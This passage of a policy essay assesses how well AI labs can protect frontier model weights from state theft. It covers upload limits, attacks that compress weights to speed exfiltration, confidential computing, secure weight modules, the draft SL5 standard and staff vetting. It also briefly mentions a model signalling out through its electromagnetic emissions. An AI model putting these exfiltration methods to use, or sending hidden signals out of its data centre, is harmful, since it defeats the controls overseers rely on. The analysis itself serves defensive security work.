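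Aschenbrenner gives a broader list of what states "or less advanced actors" have done, including hacking an iPhone with only its phone number, modifying Google's source code and slipping malicious code into software updates. The list is good evidence that almost every layer of a computer system has failed somewhere, but it can't show how often attacks succeed. It also mixes very different kinds of evidence. It includes the theft of 110 million customers' financial details through an air-conditioning contractor, which was a crime against a retailer, and the stealing of passwords by sound, for which RAND's evidence is an academic experiment.

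### Warheads and root keys

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage answers the pessimists with two examples of things that defenders have kept secure. One is nuclear weapons. Nobody has stolen one and destroyed a city with it, though plenty of people would like to. Brundage rejects the objection that warheads are easy to guard because they sit idle, since deterrence requires weapons that are ready for use at any time. He adds that governments have spent billions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of person-years on keeping them both ready and secure.

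Keeping nuclear warheads secure is an achievement, but it is weak evidence about defending against the attackers who matter most for AI. A thief can't copy a warhead, its absence would be noticed, and taking one could start a war. The states most able to steal one generally have their own. Guards have mostly had to stop terrorists and rogue insiders. Spies could copy the weapon's design, and it leaked from Los Alamos.

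Brundage's other example is closer to AI. When a browser connects to a bank, it trusts the bank's site because a certificate authority has vouched for it with a digital signature. That trust leads back to a private root key, a number that fits in a few kilobytes. Anyone who stole it could impersonate almost any website. Practice varies between authorities, but they usually protect a root key like this:

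1. Staff work in a locked room with a computer that stays off every network. They attach a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that generates the key internally and never releases it unencrypted.
2. They divide control of the module among several people, each with a smart card or passphrase. Switching it on might take three out of seven of them, so one bribed employee can't use the key.
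3. They follow a written script while witnesses or an auditor watch and a camera records. They also log the serial numbers of the sealed bags that hold the equipment, to reveal any interference between sessions.
4. The root key signs certificates for a few intermediate keys. The staff then switch the module off and return it to a safe, with an encrypted backup at another site under the same divided control.
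5. The intermediate keys do the daily work of signing certificates for websites. If a thief gets one, the authority can cancel it and use the root key to approve a replacement.

This procedure protects the key better than it protects the system around it. In 2011 an intruder used a reseller's account to get bogus certificates from Comodo, a certificate authority. That same year, a breach of another authority, DigiNotar, exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranian users. An attacker who can make the system sign what they want has less need to steal the key, much as the contractors who gained access to Anthropic's unreleased model didn't need its weights.

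Keys in daily online use have a worse record. RAND's appendix lists repeated theft or abuse of Microsoft's code-signing keys, and an attack in which hackers used a stolen key to forge login tokens and enter the accounts of dozens of organisations. The two sets of keys are nearly the same type of asset but are stored differently, so comparing them gives better evidence that storage methods matter than any comparison between a key and a fighter aircraft.

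### Where model weights fit

| Target and outcome | Who needs access | How often it is used | What an attacker must move | Pace of change | How strongly states want it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb design: stolen | Many scientists and technicians | Daily | A few documents, or one person's memory | Fast | Very strongly |
| F-35 data: stolen | Engineers at many firms | Daily | Terabytes out | Fast during development | Strongly |
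| OPM files: stolen | Agency staff and contractors | Daily | Millions of records out | Slow | Strongly |
| Natanz controls: sabotaged | Plant staff and visiting mechanics | Constantly | A small program in | Slow | Very strongly |
| Nuclear warheads: apparently kept | Few, heavily vetted | Always ready, almost never used | A heavy object | Slow | Weakly, if they have their own |
| Root keys: mostly kept | A handful | Rarely | A few kilobytes out | Very slow | Strongly, but easier routes exist |
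| Model weights | Few to read the file, millions to use the model | Constantly | Terabytes out | Very fast | Perhaps very strongly |

So few people need to read the weights file that a lab can restrict access to it much as it would to root keys. Brundage's case rests largely on this similarity. Weights are also harder to smuggle out than anything else in the table except warheads because of their size, provided that the lab controls outgoing data better than the F-35 contractors did.

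Model weights are harder to protect than a root key because they are in constant use and labs change their models and software often. Intermediate keys do the routine signing, so a root key can stay in a safe, but chips must read the weights themselves to produce every answer, often in several data centres at once. Labs also release new models every few months and change the surrounding software far more often, so a witnessed ceremony for each change would bring work to a halt. Brundage concedes that AI research needs conversation and open access in a way that an old, well-defined weapons system does not. In these respects, weights are more like everyday signing keys, which attackers have stolen repeatedly, than root keys.

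Algorithmic secrets are short and widely scattered, so they belong near the top of the table with the bomb design. Aschenbrenner's counterexample is quantitative trading firms, which keep their edge even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation. This is encouraging about labs' ability to keep secrets from rival companies, but there is no sign that a major intelligence service has made trading firms a top priority.

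Alec Muffett's *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless* offers a gloomier comparison. AT&T tried for about two decades to control the source code of its Unix operating system. Universities needed the code for research, received it under strict licences and largely ignored the terms. The analogy breaks down because AT&T had to hand over the code it wanted to protect, while a lab can sell a model's answers without handing over the weights.

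### The thefts and successes nobody hears about

All these cases come from a sample skewed toward successful attacks. RAND was looking for ways attacks succeed, so its appendix collects successes. CSIS's *Significant Cyber Incidents Since 2006* (2014), a widely used list from a Washington think tank, also states that it focuses on successful attacks. A spy service has no reason to announce a failed theft, and a defender who stops an attack may not know how serious it was.

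A hypothetical example shows how much the public record can overstate the rate of theft. Suppose that top states try hard to steal 100 secrets, and that the public eventually hears about 40% of the thefts but only 2% of the successful defences. If half the attempts succeed, the public hears of 20 thefts and one successful defence, an apparent theft rate of 95%. If the true rate were 20%, the apparent rate would still be 83%, and if the true rate were 90%, it would be 99%. A list of famous thefts would therefore look much the same whether attackers succeeded 20% or 90% of the time.

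But the public record understates theft, because some of it is never detected. Ladish compares target lists in leaked NSA records with publicly known breaches and finds that most of the targets are not among them. For decades the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and read the traffic of governments that believed their messages were safe. The Russian hackers who corrupted SolarWinds' software updates had about 14 months inside their victims' networks, and much of what they took is still not publicly known, according to *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview with an author of RAND's report.

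The Manhattan Project shows both effects. Its counterintelligence agents handled more than 1,500 leaks, most of them careless talk, and about 100 suspected espionage cases, according to the official history quoted in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014). The agents stopped some real spies, whom few people remember, but Hall's role stayed out of public view for about fifty years and several Soviet sources remain unidentified. An official who judged the project's security in 1945 by the cases on file would have been far too confident. Root keys may also have been stolen without detection, since a state that had secretly copied one would use it sparingly.

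### Starting odds

If a leading state made stealing one lab's weights a top priority for two years, and the lab's defences stayed roughly as they are now, a reasonable starting estimate of the chance of theft would be 75%. Anything from 60% to 90% is defensible.

The four targets that fell would suggest a slightly higher figure if they were a fair sample. A standard rule for small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives five successful attacks out of six, or 83%. People remember these cases because the defence failed, so the estimate should be lower, but not by much, because Anthropic itself says it can't yet stop such attackers. An unnamed security expert cited by Aschenbrenner was even more pessimistic. The expert expected China to succeed even after a private crash programme if stealing the weights were its top priority, and thought that only something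 close to a government project could reduce the chance below 10%.

The middle of Greenblatt's target range is a 15% chance of theft over the same two years. Getting there from 75% would cut the odds of theft 17-fold, from three to one in favour to nearly six to one against. The contrast between root keys and everyday signing keys suggests that storing an asset differently can help a great deal, but the size of the benefit is unknown because nobody has published how many top-priority operations root keys have survived. None of these cases combines a very large file in constant use with a strict, enforced limit on how much data can leave the building, so whether that combination would hold against a state has to be judged from the engineering rather than from precedent.

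## Keeping the weights inside the data centre

A model with a trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, takes up two terabytes. A 500-word answer from that model takes up about three kilobytes, so stealing the whole model means moving as much data as about 670 million answers. The strongest technical argument for optimism rests on this difference in size. Customers and most of the lab's own researchers need only the answers, and almost nobody needs to copy the model itself. A lab can therefore limit how fast data leaves its data centre, at a rate that allows ordinary work but makes copying out the model impractical.

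Brundage sketches what success would look like. The cables would carry only approved kinds of data, up to a set volume each day, and anything that didn't fit the pattern would trigger a careful review. Nobody would get near the chips unless several people knew the reason and watched. No copy of the weights would leave until several parties had signed off. The lab could tighten these rules for its most sensitive models and relax them for the rest, and well-funded teams would test them by trying to break in. Brundage says none of this is trivial, but has yet to see an argument that it is impossible.

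*Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* points out that weights can leave a data centre only through the internet connection or physically, for instance on a hard drive carried through the front door. Their size is an obstacle only on the first route. A two-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, but sending that much data through a monitored cable without being noticed would take a long time.

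### Upload limits

An upload limit caps how much data may leave a data centre in a given time. Ryan Greenblatt proposed the idea for AI labs in 2024, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Most defences fail once an intruder controls the computers that run the model. An upload limit can still hold if a separate device enforces it on the outgoing cable, because no software on the servers can push more bytes through. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used.

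An attacker who can hide 10 gigabytes a day in normal traffic would need 200 days to copy the two-terabyte model. Compressing the file 16-fold would reduce it to 125 gigabytes and the time to 12.5 days. With 100-fold compression, the theft would take 2 days. The table adds two tighter limits. The last is an example from RAND, which suggests limiting some internal systems to less than 1% of the size of the weights per year, or 20 gigabytes for this model.

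| What an attacker can get out | No compression (2 TB) | 4-fold (500 GB) | 16-fold (125 GB) | 100-fold (20 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GB a day | 200 days | 50 days | 12.5 days | 2 days |
| 1 GB a day | 5.5 years | 1.4 years | 125 days | 20 days |
| 20 GB a year | 100 years | 25 years | 6.25 years | 1 year |

A slow theft is less useful to the thief, because the model may be out of date by the time the last piece arrives. It also gives the lab longer to notice. If the lab has a 1% chance each day of spotting the leak, it has an 87% chance of catching a 200-day theft, a 12% chance for a 12.5-day theft and a 2% chance for a 2-day theft. Software that checks whether outputs come from the right weights could slow a thief further. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, estimate that it would stretch the theft of a one-terabyte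 model from about a day to more than 200 days.

### How far a thief could compress the weights

Labs often run models compressed two-fold or four-fold, but no further, because the models have to answer quickly and well. A thief can compress a model further, accept a damaged copy, and repair it later with extra training. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (January 2026), Brown, Rivera and colleagues measured how much difference this makes. They compressed two small open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen2 family, decompressed them, trained them a little more, and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

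| Model | Original score | Scores after compression and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B (1.5 billion parameters) | 56.5 | 55.5 at 8-fold; 54.9 at 14-fold; 48.4 at 28-fold |
| Qwen2-7B (7 billion parameters) | 70.5 | 65.5 at 5-fold; 61.2 at 7-fold; 48.5 at 10.5-fold |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at 14-fold compression, which the paper describes as 16-fold. The larger model did much worse, losing nearly half of its score above guessing at 10.5-fold. The two results are hard to compare because the smaller model got a billion tokens of repair training and the larger one only 50 million.

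In their abstract, Brown and colleagues describe up to 100-fold compression with minimal trade-offs, but the evidence for that is indirect. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, they measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals. The match stayed close up to 160-fold compression, but they did not run full evaluations of the compressed model, and a small error in the weights doesn't guarantee that the model still works. So in the upload-limit table, the 16-fold column is supported by results from one small model, and the 100-fold column is an extrapolation. MMLU mostly tests knowledge, whereas a state would want a frontier model for long research or hacking tasks, and compression might reduce performance on those more.

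On the other hand, a state could do far more repair. A billion tokens was only about 0.01% of Qwen2's training data. A lab that sets its cap too high may lose the model, so it should plan for compression well beyond what anyone has demonstrated. In 2024, RAND similarly advised labs to treat the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are, and preferably smaller still. RAND also warned that a thief might need only part of a model. Many frontier models consist of semi-independent sections called experts, and a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous abilities.

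Brown and colleagues also tried three defences. The first was to train a model so that its weights were harder to compress, which would lengthen a theft by 3 to 10%, from 12.5 days to fewer than 14. The second was a "moving target", in which the lab keeps rearranging the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. The researchers found an easy way to defeat this for a single layer, but recovering a whole model was much harder. The method may therefore delay a thief, but labs shouldn't rely on it.

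The researchers found the third defence, a forensic watermark, the most promising. The lab makes tiny changes to the weights that encode when and where each copy was in use. Marking one layer took a tenth of a second on a single chip, and the researchers could still read the whole mark without error after training the model further. If a stolen model surfaced, the lab could prove where it came from and focus its investigation on the site that leaked it.

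The test was mild, though. It used 1.2 million tokens of further training, about one eight-hundredth of what the smaller model received in the compression experiment, and Brown and colleagues did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark. A watermark also can't stop a theft, and the lab needs the stolen file to read it. Criminals who publish or sell the weights would expose themselves, but a state that runs the model in its own secret data centres would not. The watermark takes few enough resources to be worth having, but it helps least against states, which are the most important attackers here.

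### Why a cap suits a research model better than a public one

A cap on uploads has to leave room for the data that legitimate users need. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user of a text service receives about ten pages a day, or 30 kilobytes. With 100 million users, that is three terabytes a day, which is more than the whole model. A reply on the LessWrong copy of the post calls it a "core assumption" of upload limits that normal traffic and the weights are of comparable size. For a mass-market product, a cap that lets through a day's answers to all customers would also let through the model. A lab with such a product has to rely on finding stolen data hidden among the answers, and loses the guarantee that made the cap attractive.

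Model weights can be stolen much faster from a service that sends out images as well as text. Brown and colleagues estimated how long it would take to steal a model of 1.8 trillion parameters from a public service. On their assumptions, a thief limited to text would need about 16 years without compression and six months with 32-fold compression. If the average user also receives one image a day, the theft would take about four months without compression and four days with it. They therefore suggest putting the language model on separate servers from the systems that generate images and sound, so that only text has to leave the language model's servers.

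Labs can also compress the answers. Rinberg and colleagues used a small language model to compress chat text losslessly to about a tenth of its size. Asking the model for a shorter version first reduced it to 3 or 4%. In the most extreme version, the strongest model would only answer yes or no to questions from a weaker model, which would write the text the user sees. On easier benchmarks, ten such answers, which carry ten bits in total, let the weaker model solve between 23 and 72% of the problems that previously only the stronger model could solve. The share was between 7 and 38% on harder benchmarks.

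These percentages overstate how well the method works, because the strong model could see the correct solution when it answered. On some tests, the weak model also improved almost as much by questioning itself. On grade-school maths problems, it recovered 19% alone and 23% with help. Compressing text is practical and would let a lab tighten its cap about tenfold, but the yes-or-no scheme is still a research idea.

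A model that only the lab's own staff use is much easier to protect. If a thief could compress the weights 16-fold, the lab would have to keep total outflow from a two-terabyte model below about 171 megabytes a day to delay their theft by two years. That is about 28 million words a day, or 14,000 for each of 2,000 employees. If the thief could compress the weights 100-fold, the limit would fall to about 2,300 words each. The first limit is generous for people who read the model's answers, and compressing the answers before they leave the data centre would make even the second comfortable. Either would be tight if hundreds of thousands of AI agents outside the boundary depended on the model.

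RAND's experts disagreed sharply about this measure. Some called it an incredibly useful tool that would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought it ineffective and severely harmful to that work. Based on the arithmetic, each side could be right about a different product. The measure seems better suited to the unreleased research model, whose theft would probably also do the most harm.

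*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is mainly meant for the same case, a lab that is close to automating its own AI research and earns more from that research than from selling access. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together security staff from labs, data centre companies and government, produced the draft. The lab's whole research network would have no outside connections. Within it, the weights would stay in "Weight Enclaves", each in a single building with a hardware cap on what may leave. Work that needs a lot of data would happen inside the enclave. The model's intermediate reasoning would stay there too, or the model would send out only a plan for weaker models outside to carry out.

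Upload limits are technically simple, but labs have so far used weaker forms, such as Anthropic's network-level limits on outgoing traffic. Weights could also be stolen without anyone breaking the limit. It has to cover the whole site, because small allowances on thousands of servers add up to a large total. It doesn't protect a forgotten copy stored elsewhere, and it depends on dangerous models staying large. At four bits per parameter, a 30-billion-parameter model takes up 15 gigabytes, which an attacker moving 10 gigabytes a day could copy in a day and a half. Both Thiergart and colleagues and RAND say that labs would need another approach if small models became capable enough to be dangerous.

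Training is an exception to the claim that useful work needs only small outputs. Labs increasingly want to train one model across several data centres, which must exchange huge amounts of data. Under the draft standard, data above the cap must travel between enclaves on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this might make such training infeasible, and list the question as open.

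### Narrow interfaces and shared approval

A cap limits the damage when everything inside the boundary has gone wrong. Narrow interfaces are meant to keep it from going wrong, by letting people use the weights without ever being able to read them. The public already works this way, since a customer sends text and gets text back. RAND's benchmark for SL3 extends the principle to the lab's own staff and offers three versions:

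- Staff use only functions that the security team has checked, such as one that runs the model or one that helps to fine-tune it.
- Staff run any code they like on a server that holds the weights, but very little can come out. RAND's example is 400 kilobytes an hour, about 3.5 gigabytes a year.
- Staff work freely in a sealed room with no network connection, and guards make sure that no storage device goes in or out.

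All three would stop an employee, or someone using an employee's account, from simply copying the file. Their weak point is the checking, because a function that looks harmless when used once may give away the weights when used millions of times. Brundage notes that outsiders have extracted parts of models through badly designed public interfaces. Research is harder to support this way than ordinary use, because much of the popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings gives its user the full weights. Brundage wants governments and donors to pay for well-documented interface designs that every lab could adopt.

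Individual quotas need to be combined with an overall cap. RAND suggests that approved researchers might each receive one gigabyte of output a month, with perhaps 50 such accounts. At 16-fold compression, a thief would need more than ten years to remove a two-terabyte model through one account, but only two and a half months through all 50.

A lab sometimes has to copy its weights, for example to open a new data centre. RAND would require several people to approve each copy, including a senior executive such as the head of security, and would let no more than 20 people make copies. The approval rule stops a lone insider or a thief with one stolen account. It needs no new technology, and Anthropic already requires a second employee to approve access to its weights.

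The number of people who can approve a copy matters as much as the number of signatures required. If 20 people can approve a copy, any two of them are enough, and a spy service has a 5% chance of recruiting each one, then it has a 26% chance of recruiting at least two. Requiring three signatures lowers the chance of recruiting enough approvers to 8%. Requiring two signatures but trusting only five people lowers it to about 2%. This supports the RAND experts who thought that weights could not be secure unless very few people had access, though others called such cuts unnecessary or infeasible. Requiring more signatures doesn't help if honest approvers routinely approve whatever a colleague asks for.

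### Confidential computing

Encryption protects the weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them in order to use them. Confidential computing uses features built into the hardware to protect them at that moment as well. In outline, it works like this:

1. The lab stores the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key in a separate system.
2. When a server starts, its chip produces a signed statement of exactly which code it is running. This is called attestation.
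3. The key system compares the statement with a list of approved code and releases the key only if they match.
4. The chip decrypts the weights in a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read, and encrypts the answers before they leave.

If confidential computing works as intended, neither a hacker who takes over the server's operating system nor an administrator at the cloud company that owns the machine can read the weights. RAND's experts, who disagreed about much else, overwhelmingly agreed that it was a strategic next step in protecting weights, although the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024.

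Confidential computing is now partly ready. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked it fourth in importance among measures for AI security. The big cloud providers and chip makers all sell some version of it. Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to use it for models in commercial service. But the paper describes a substantial gap between demonstrations and working systems. Different makers' chips have no common standard for attestation, managing the keys at scale is complicated, and security teams don't yet know how to investigate an incident inside an area they have deliberately made unreadable. Most of the work covers running models, and training has had less attention even though it exposes the same weights.

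The protection also has limits. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's current chips control who may read the weights in their memory but don't encrypt them there, because encryption would slow every calculation too much. Someone with physical access to the hardware might therefore still recover the weights. The protected zone covers at most one rack of machines, and a single chip without the feature is enough to break the protection. The paper estimates that using the protection slows models by roughly 10 to 20% and says that most run without it.

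Thiergart and colleagues add that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor for part of their security, and that commercial chip makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. They also note that attestation proves only that approved code is running. A thief might still combine several approved operations to get data out, and today's products have no mechanism to prevent that. Confidential computing is a strong defence against remote hackers and cloud staff, but a much weaker one against a state that can physically reach the machines.

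### Secure weight modules

The secure weight module is a more ambitious proposal, meant to protect against physical attacks. It would be a sealed device that stores the weights, does all the model's calculations inside, and allows only a few fixed operations from outside, such as submitting a question and receiving an answer. The hardware security modules that protect root keys work on the same principle, but they hold a few kilobytes and do simple calculations. A weight module would need something close to a full AI chip inside the sealed device.

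A secure weight module would be more secure than a server with confidential computing because it would be simpler. The server depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them might expose the weights. The module would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions that an intruder could repurpose. This simplicity might even allow engineers to prove mathematically that certain leaks cannot happen. The module would also erase its secrets if it detected someone opening it.

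Nobody has built a module that can run a frontier model. Gekker and colleagues think a complete one is probably several years from production. They cite estimates of 18 months to 4 years for developing casings that can resist a state, and suggest that labs would want to keep the loss in chip performance below 10%. Their experts ranked the module eighth in importance.

Even a perfect module would protect only the models inside it. The large clusters that train and modify the weights would still need other defences. A design flaw could be worse than a software bug, because the lab might have to replace the devices. The model's answers would also leave the module, so distillation would remain possible.

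### The exits that remain

With these measures, a frontier model can be in constant use without being bound to leak. A strict cap on outbound data lets an internal model work all day while making theft over the network take years. The remaining routes for theft are those where the size of the file doesn't slow the thief down.

An attacker could take the hardware. Stolen drives are useless without the key, but chips in operation hold readable weights, and a state that can place an agent in the building, or seize the building, might be able to extract those weights. The drives that carry weights between enclaves are another target. An attacker could also find or plant a flaw in the chips that enforce the rules, including those in the device that enforces the cap. Because labs share suppliers, one such flaw could expose several labs at once, and labs have to order stronger chips from the designers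 years in advance. Or an attacker could subvert the people who approve copies, write the list of trusted code or set the cap.

A rough calculation shows how much these routes matter. Suppose the 75% starting estimate for a top-priority operation against one lab over two years combines three independent risks of theft: 60% over the network, 20% through hardware, and 22% through the people who approve transfers. This split is a guess. If a strict cap, which is a fairly simple measure, reduced the network risk to 5% and changed nothing else, the total would fall from 75% to about 41%. To reach the 15% in the middle of Greenblatt's target range, the lab would also have to cut each of the other two risks to about 5%, and the size of the weights doesn't help with either.

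## The parts that take years: buildings, chips, suppliers and staff

To reduce the risks that remain after an upload limit, a lab has to change its buildings, chips, suppliers and staff. Pessimists about timing argue that if a lab waits to make these changes until its models plainly need top-level security, it will be years behind, no matter how much money it has by then.

In *Why Security Comes First*, written shortly before the second Trump administration took office, Brundage argued that security is even more urgent than safety, though people should work on both at once. AI can speed up safety research, because a reasonably safe model can help researchers design better training for its successor. But secure chips, data centres and clearances take longer to put in place than the gap between two generations of models.

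### What the SL5 Standard asks for

The draft SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues is the most detailed public list of the steps that take years. It adds 43 controls, in 10 families, to SP 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST's) catalogue of security controls. A lab at SL5 would also need many ordinary controls. This first version covers only the measures that a lab must plan years ahead to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

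The building rules come from the standard that US intelligence agencies use for rooms where staff handle their most sensitive secrets. Every machine on the protected network, and every office where people use that network, must be inside a "Red Zone". The zone's walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, with no gaps around pipes or cables and no windows unless safety codes require them. Shielding blocks radio signals, and power conditioning prevents eavesdroppers from using the electricity supply to learn about the computations. Racks that process the weights need a second shield that cuts signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. These measures defend against spies who read secrets from a machine's emissions, and against a model that varies those emissions to send messages out.

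Builders have to include most of this from the start. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank report informed by consultations with 21 security experts, found that building security in is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and sometimes the only option. Companies plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, and a hall finished without shielding in 2026 may still hold their best models in 2029. The usual industry standards won't fix this, because they rarely recommend enough protection against emissions for unclassified sites, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*.

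Chips have a firmer deadline, called tapeout, when the designer sends the finished design to the factory. The draft requires AI chips that control access to their own memory, so that an intruder who has taken over the server still can't read that memory. The chips must also encrypt data passing between them, run only signed code and resist physical tampering. A lab has to put these features in its purchase contract while the designer is still settling the architecture, then test a sample on delivery. If it asks after tapeout, it has to wait for a later generation. The lab can work around one weakness without the chip designer's help. A thief could combine approved operations to leak data, so the lab can restrict its chips to a small set of programs that it has checked for leaks, singly and in combination. This makes the lab's own engineering harder.

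A backdoor added to a chip during manufacture can bypass every other protection, however well the chip was designed. The supply-chain controls call for X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests of critical parts. They also require contract terms that bind the suppliers' own suppliers, and checks on companies four or five steps removed from the lab. This is slow because the lab first has to find out who made everything, down to the cables and cooling equipment that IAPS also lists as targets. Some components come from China, and the lab may have no trusted alternative. Thiergart said in *Security* (2025), a conference talk, that there is no time to move the whole supply chain to the United States. Labs will need measures that compensate for untrusted parts.

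Under the draft, for example, traffic between a lab's sites has to pass through two encryption devices in series, made by different companies. If a state has a 10% chance of having a secret way into each device, and the chances are independent, it has a 1% chance of having a way into both. AI chips can't protect each other this way because each one works on decrypted data, so a single compromised chip can expose what it processes.

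The supply chain is also the least developed part of the draft. Ten of its 43 controls mostly refer the reader to existing NIST guidance. At least one slow step has no foreseeable end date. Labs are supposed to screen all incoming data for content designed to corrupt their models, but Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available methods don't work against sophisticated attackers.

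### Vetting a workforce from many countries

The draft assigns every job to one of five Sensitivity Levels. All staff fill in a private version of the form that the US government uses for security clearances, and the top two levels also require interviews with the employee and references. The lab repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at level 5 may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must always be present.

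Vetting is meant to catch planted applicants and employees whose debts or foreign ties a spy service could exploit. It is worse at catching people who volunteer to spy out of conviction. Klaus Fuchs passed a review by British security, which had powers that no private employer has. Collecting vetting forms also creates a new target, since they would hold the kind of personal details that hackers took from the Office of Personnel Management.

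When screening staff, a lab may use only sources that are legally open to private companies, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough against the strongest states. They updated the standard's web version in June 2026, according to *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard*. The revised control in that version, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, sets out two options, a formal partnership with the government or the labs' own five-level scheme. The partnership would give the strongest assurance but might require new legal authority, which a lab can't create itself.

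Existing law also hinders staff vetting. Most frontier labs are headquartered in California, where an employer that commissions an investigative report on an applicant must disclose what it will cover, get written permission and let the applicant request a copy. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites Senate testimony that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company shouldn't show a counterintelligence assessment to the person it concerns. The government could keep the sensitive material and send the lab only a recommendation. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 lists vetting among the kinds of help that agencies may offer AI companies.

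Hiring only US citizens would simplify the checks, but labs would lose too many of their researchers. In July 2023, about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. This figure overstates the share of non-citizens because it includes naturalised Americans and Americans who studied abroad. The labs publish no figures of their own, but Thiergart, who works closely with the labs, called the proportion of non-citizens among their technical staff "extremely high" and thought the labs couldn't replace some of them.

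The United States briefly tried something close to a nationality rule. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the country. Anthropic had no way to screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

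Just Security recommends vetting staff according to what they can access. For most employees, labs would check only immigration status and official watch lists. Those who query unreleased models would also face a review of their travel, business ties and contacts with certain countries. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would go through something like a government security clearance. US arms-export rules already work partly this way, since nationality alone doesn't bar someone from seeing controlled data. But the government has a policy of denying licence applications for Chinese nationals, so labs would probably have to exclude them from some weapons-related tests.

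This is a sensible approach for model weights, because few people need to touch the file. It is hard to apply under the March draft, where the Red Zones cover the entire research network. If 2,000 researchers use the network, 200 of them reach level 5, and one escort can watch five people, the other 1,800 would need 360 escorts, but the lab would have only 200 qualified people. The revised screening control instead covers unescorted access to the much smaller Weight Enclaves. If the Task Force makes the same change throughout, the number of escorts needed becomes manageable. But the vetting would then do less to protect algorithmic secrets, which far more of the staff know.

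### Building now and switching on later

The SL5 Task Force accepts most of the pessimists' premises but argues that a lab can start the slow steps now and put off the disruptive ones. The lab can build shielded halls, order suitable chips and set up a vetting programme while researchers carry on much as before. When it decides that a model needs full protection, it would disconnect the network, move the weights into enclaves and enforce strict rules on code and access. The Task Force wants that switch to take no more than six months.

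About 100 specialists have worked on the plan since March 2025. The draft's acknowledgements include OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, though this doesn't mean they endorse every point. According to MATS, a research training programme, Thiergart's team is now building prototypes of mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier labs.

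Six months is still an untested goal, since no lab has made the switch. To avoid the flood of requests that *Implications of the AI security gap* predicted, staff would have to rehearse well before the lab decides to switch. A lab that wants full protection on 1 July 2028 has to commit by the start of that year, with its buildings finished and its chips installed, and possibly before the model that justifies these measures exists.

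Labs may not be able to do the slow steps alone. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme that the White House would coordinate over two to three years. Sella Nevo, a co-author of RAND's 2024 report, argues that companies will underinvest because others would bear most of the harm from a theft, and because a lab that spends heavily on security alone falls behind its rivals. Nevo's plan for buildings has three steps:

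1. Government agencies study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, which existing sites they could convert, and what legal powers they would need.
2. The Department of Defense or the Department of Energy runs small pilot sites that can operate frontier models but not train them. The sites test equipment, train staff and serve as an emergency refuge for a model that turns out to be critical after training.
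3. The government builds full-scale facilities together with industry, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. It owns them, and public-private partnerships operate them, as at the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

Meanwhile, other agencies would release anti-tamper technology that the government has kept to itself, map the supply chain and perhaps stockpile critical parts. The National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA would test the most important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with the methods of a hostile state, including unknown software flaws and physical break-ins. Labs can't buy such tests because commercial testers don't have those methods.

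The schedule for the buildings is tight because the study, pilots and construction happen one after another. If the study took six months, the pilots a year and construction 18 months, the total would be three years, the top of Nevo's range, with no allowance for delay. Nevo does not give a schedule for each step or break down the cost.

Some of this work has begun, mostly as draft documents. NIST invited Thiergart to present the SL5 draft at a workshop in July, and a speaker from RAND to discuss a standard for SL3 (NIST, 2026). NIST has also drafted its own publication on AI data centres, SP 800-239, which the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* describes as voluntary and meant to lay the groundwork for later guidelines.

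### Will the models arrive first?

Anthropic thinks it is plausible that "as soon as early 2027" its systems could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields including weapons development and AI. A state would have more reason to steal such a model than any of today's models.

| Milestone | Estimate | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates or greatly speeds up large research teams | Anthropic: plausible as soon as early 2027 | Early 2027 at the earliest |
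| AI builds the next generation of AI by itself | Anthropic's chief executive, January 2026: perhaps one to two years away | 2027 to early 2028 |
| Automated AI researchers | OpenAI, October 2025: by 2028 | By 2028 |
| Option of full SL5 | Thiergart and colleagues: 2028 or 2029 | 2028 to 2029 |
| National security sprint | Nevo: two to three years | 2029 to early 2030, if it starts in January 2027 |

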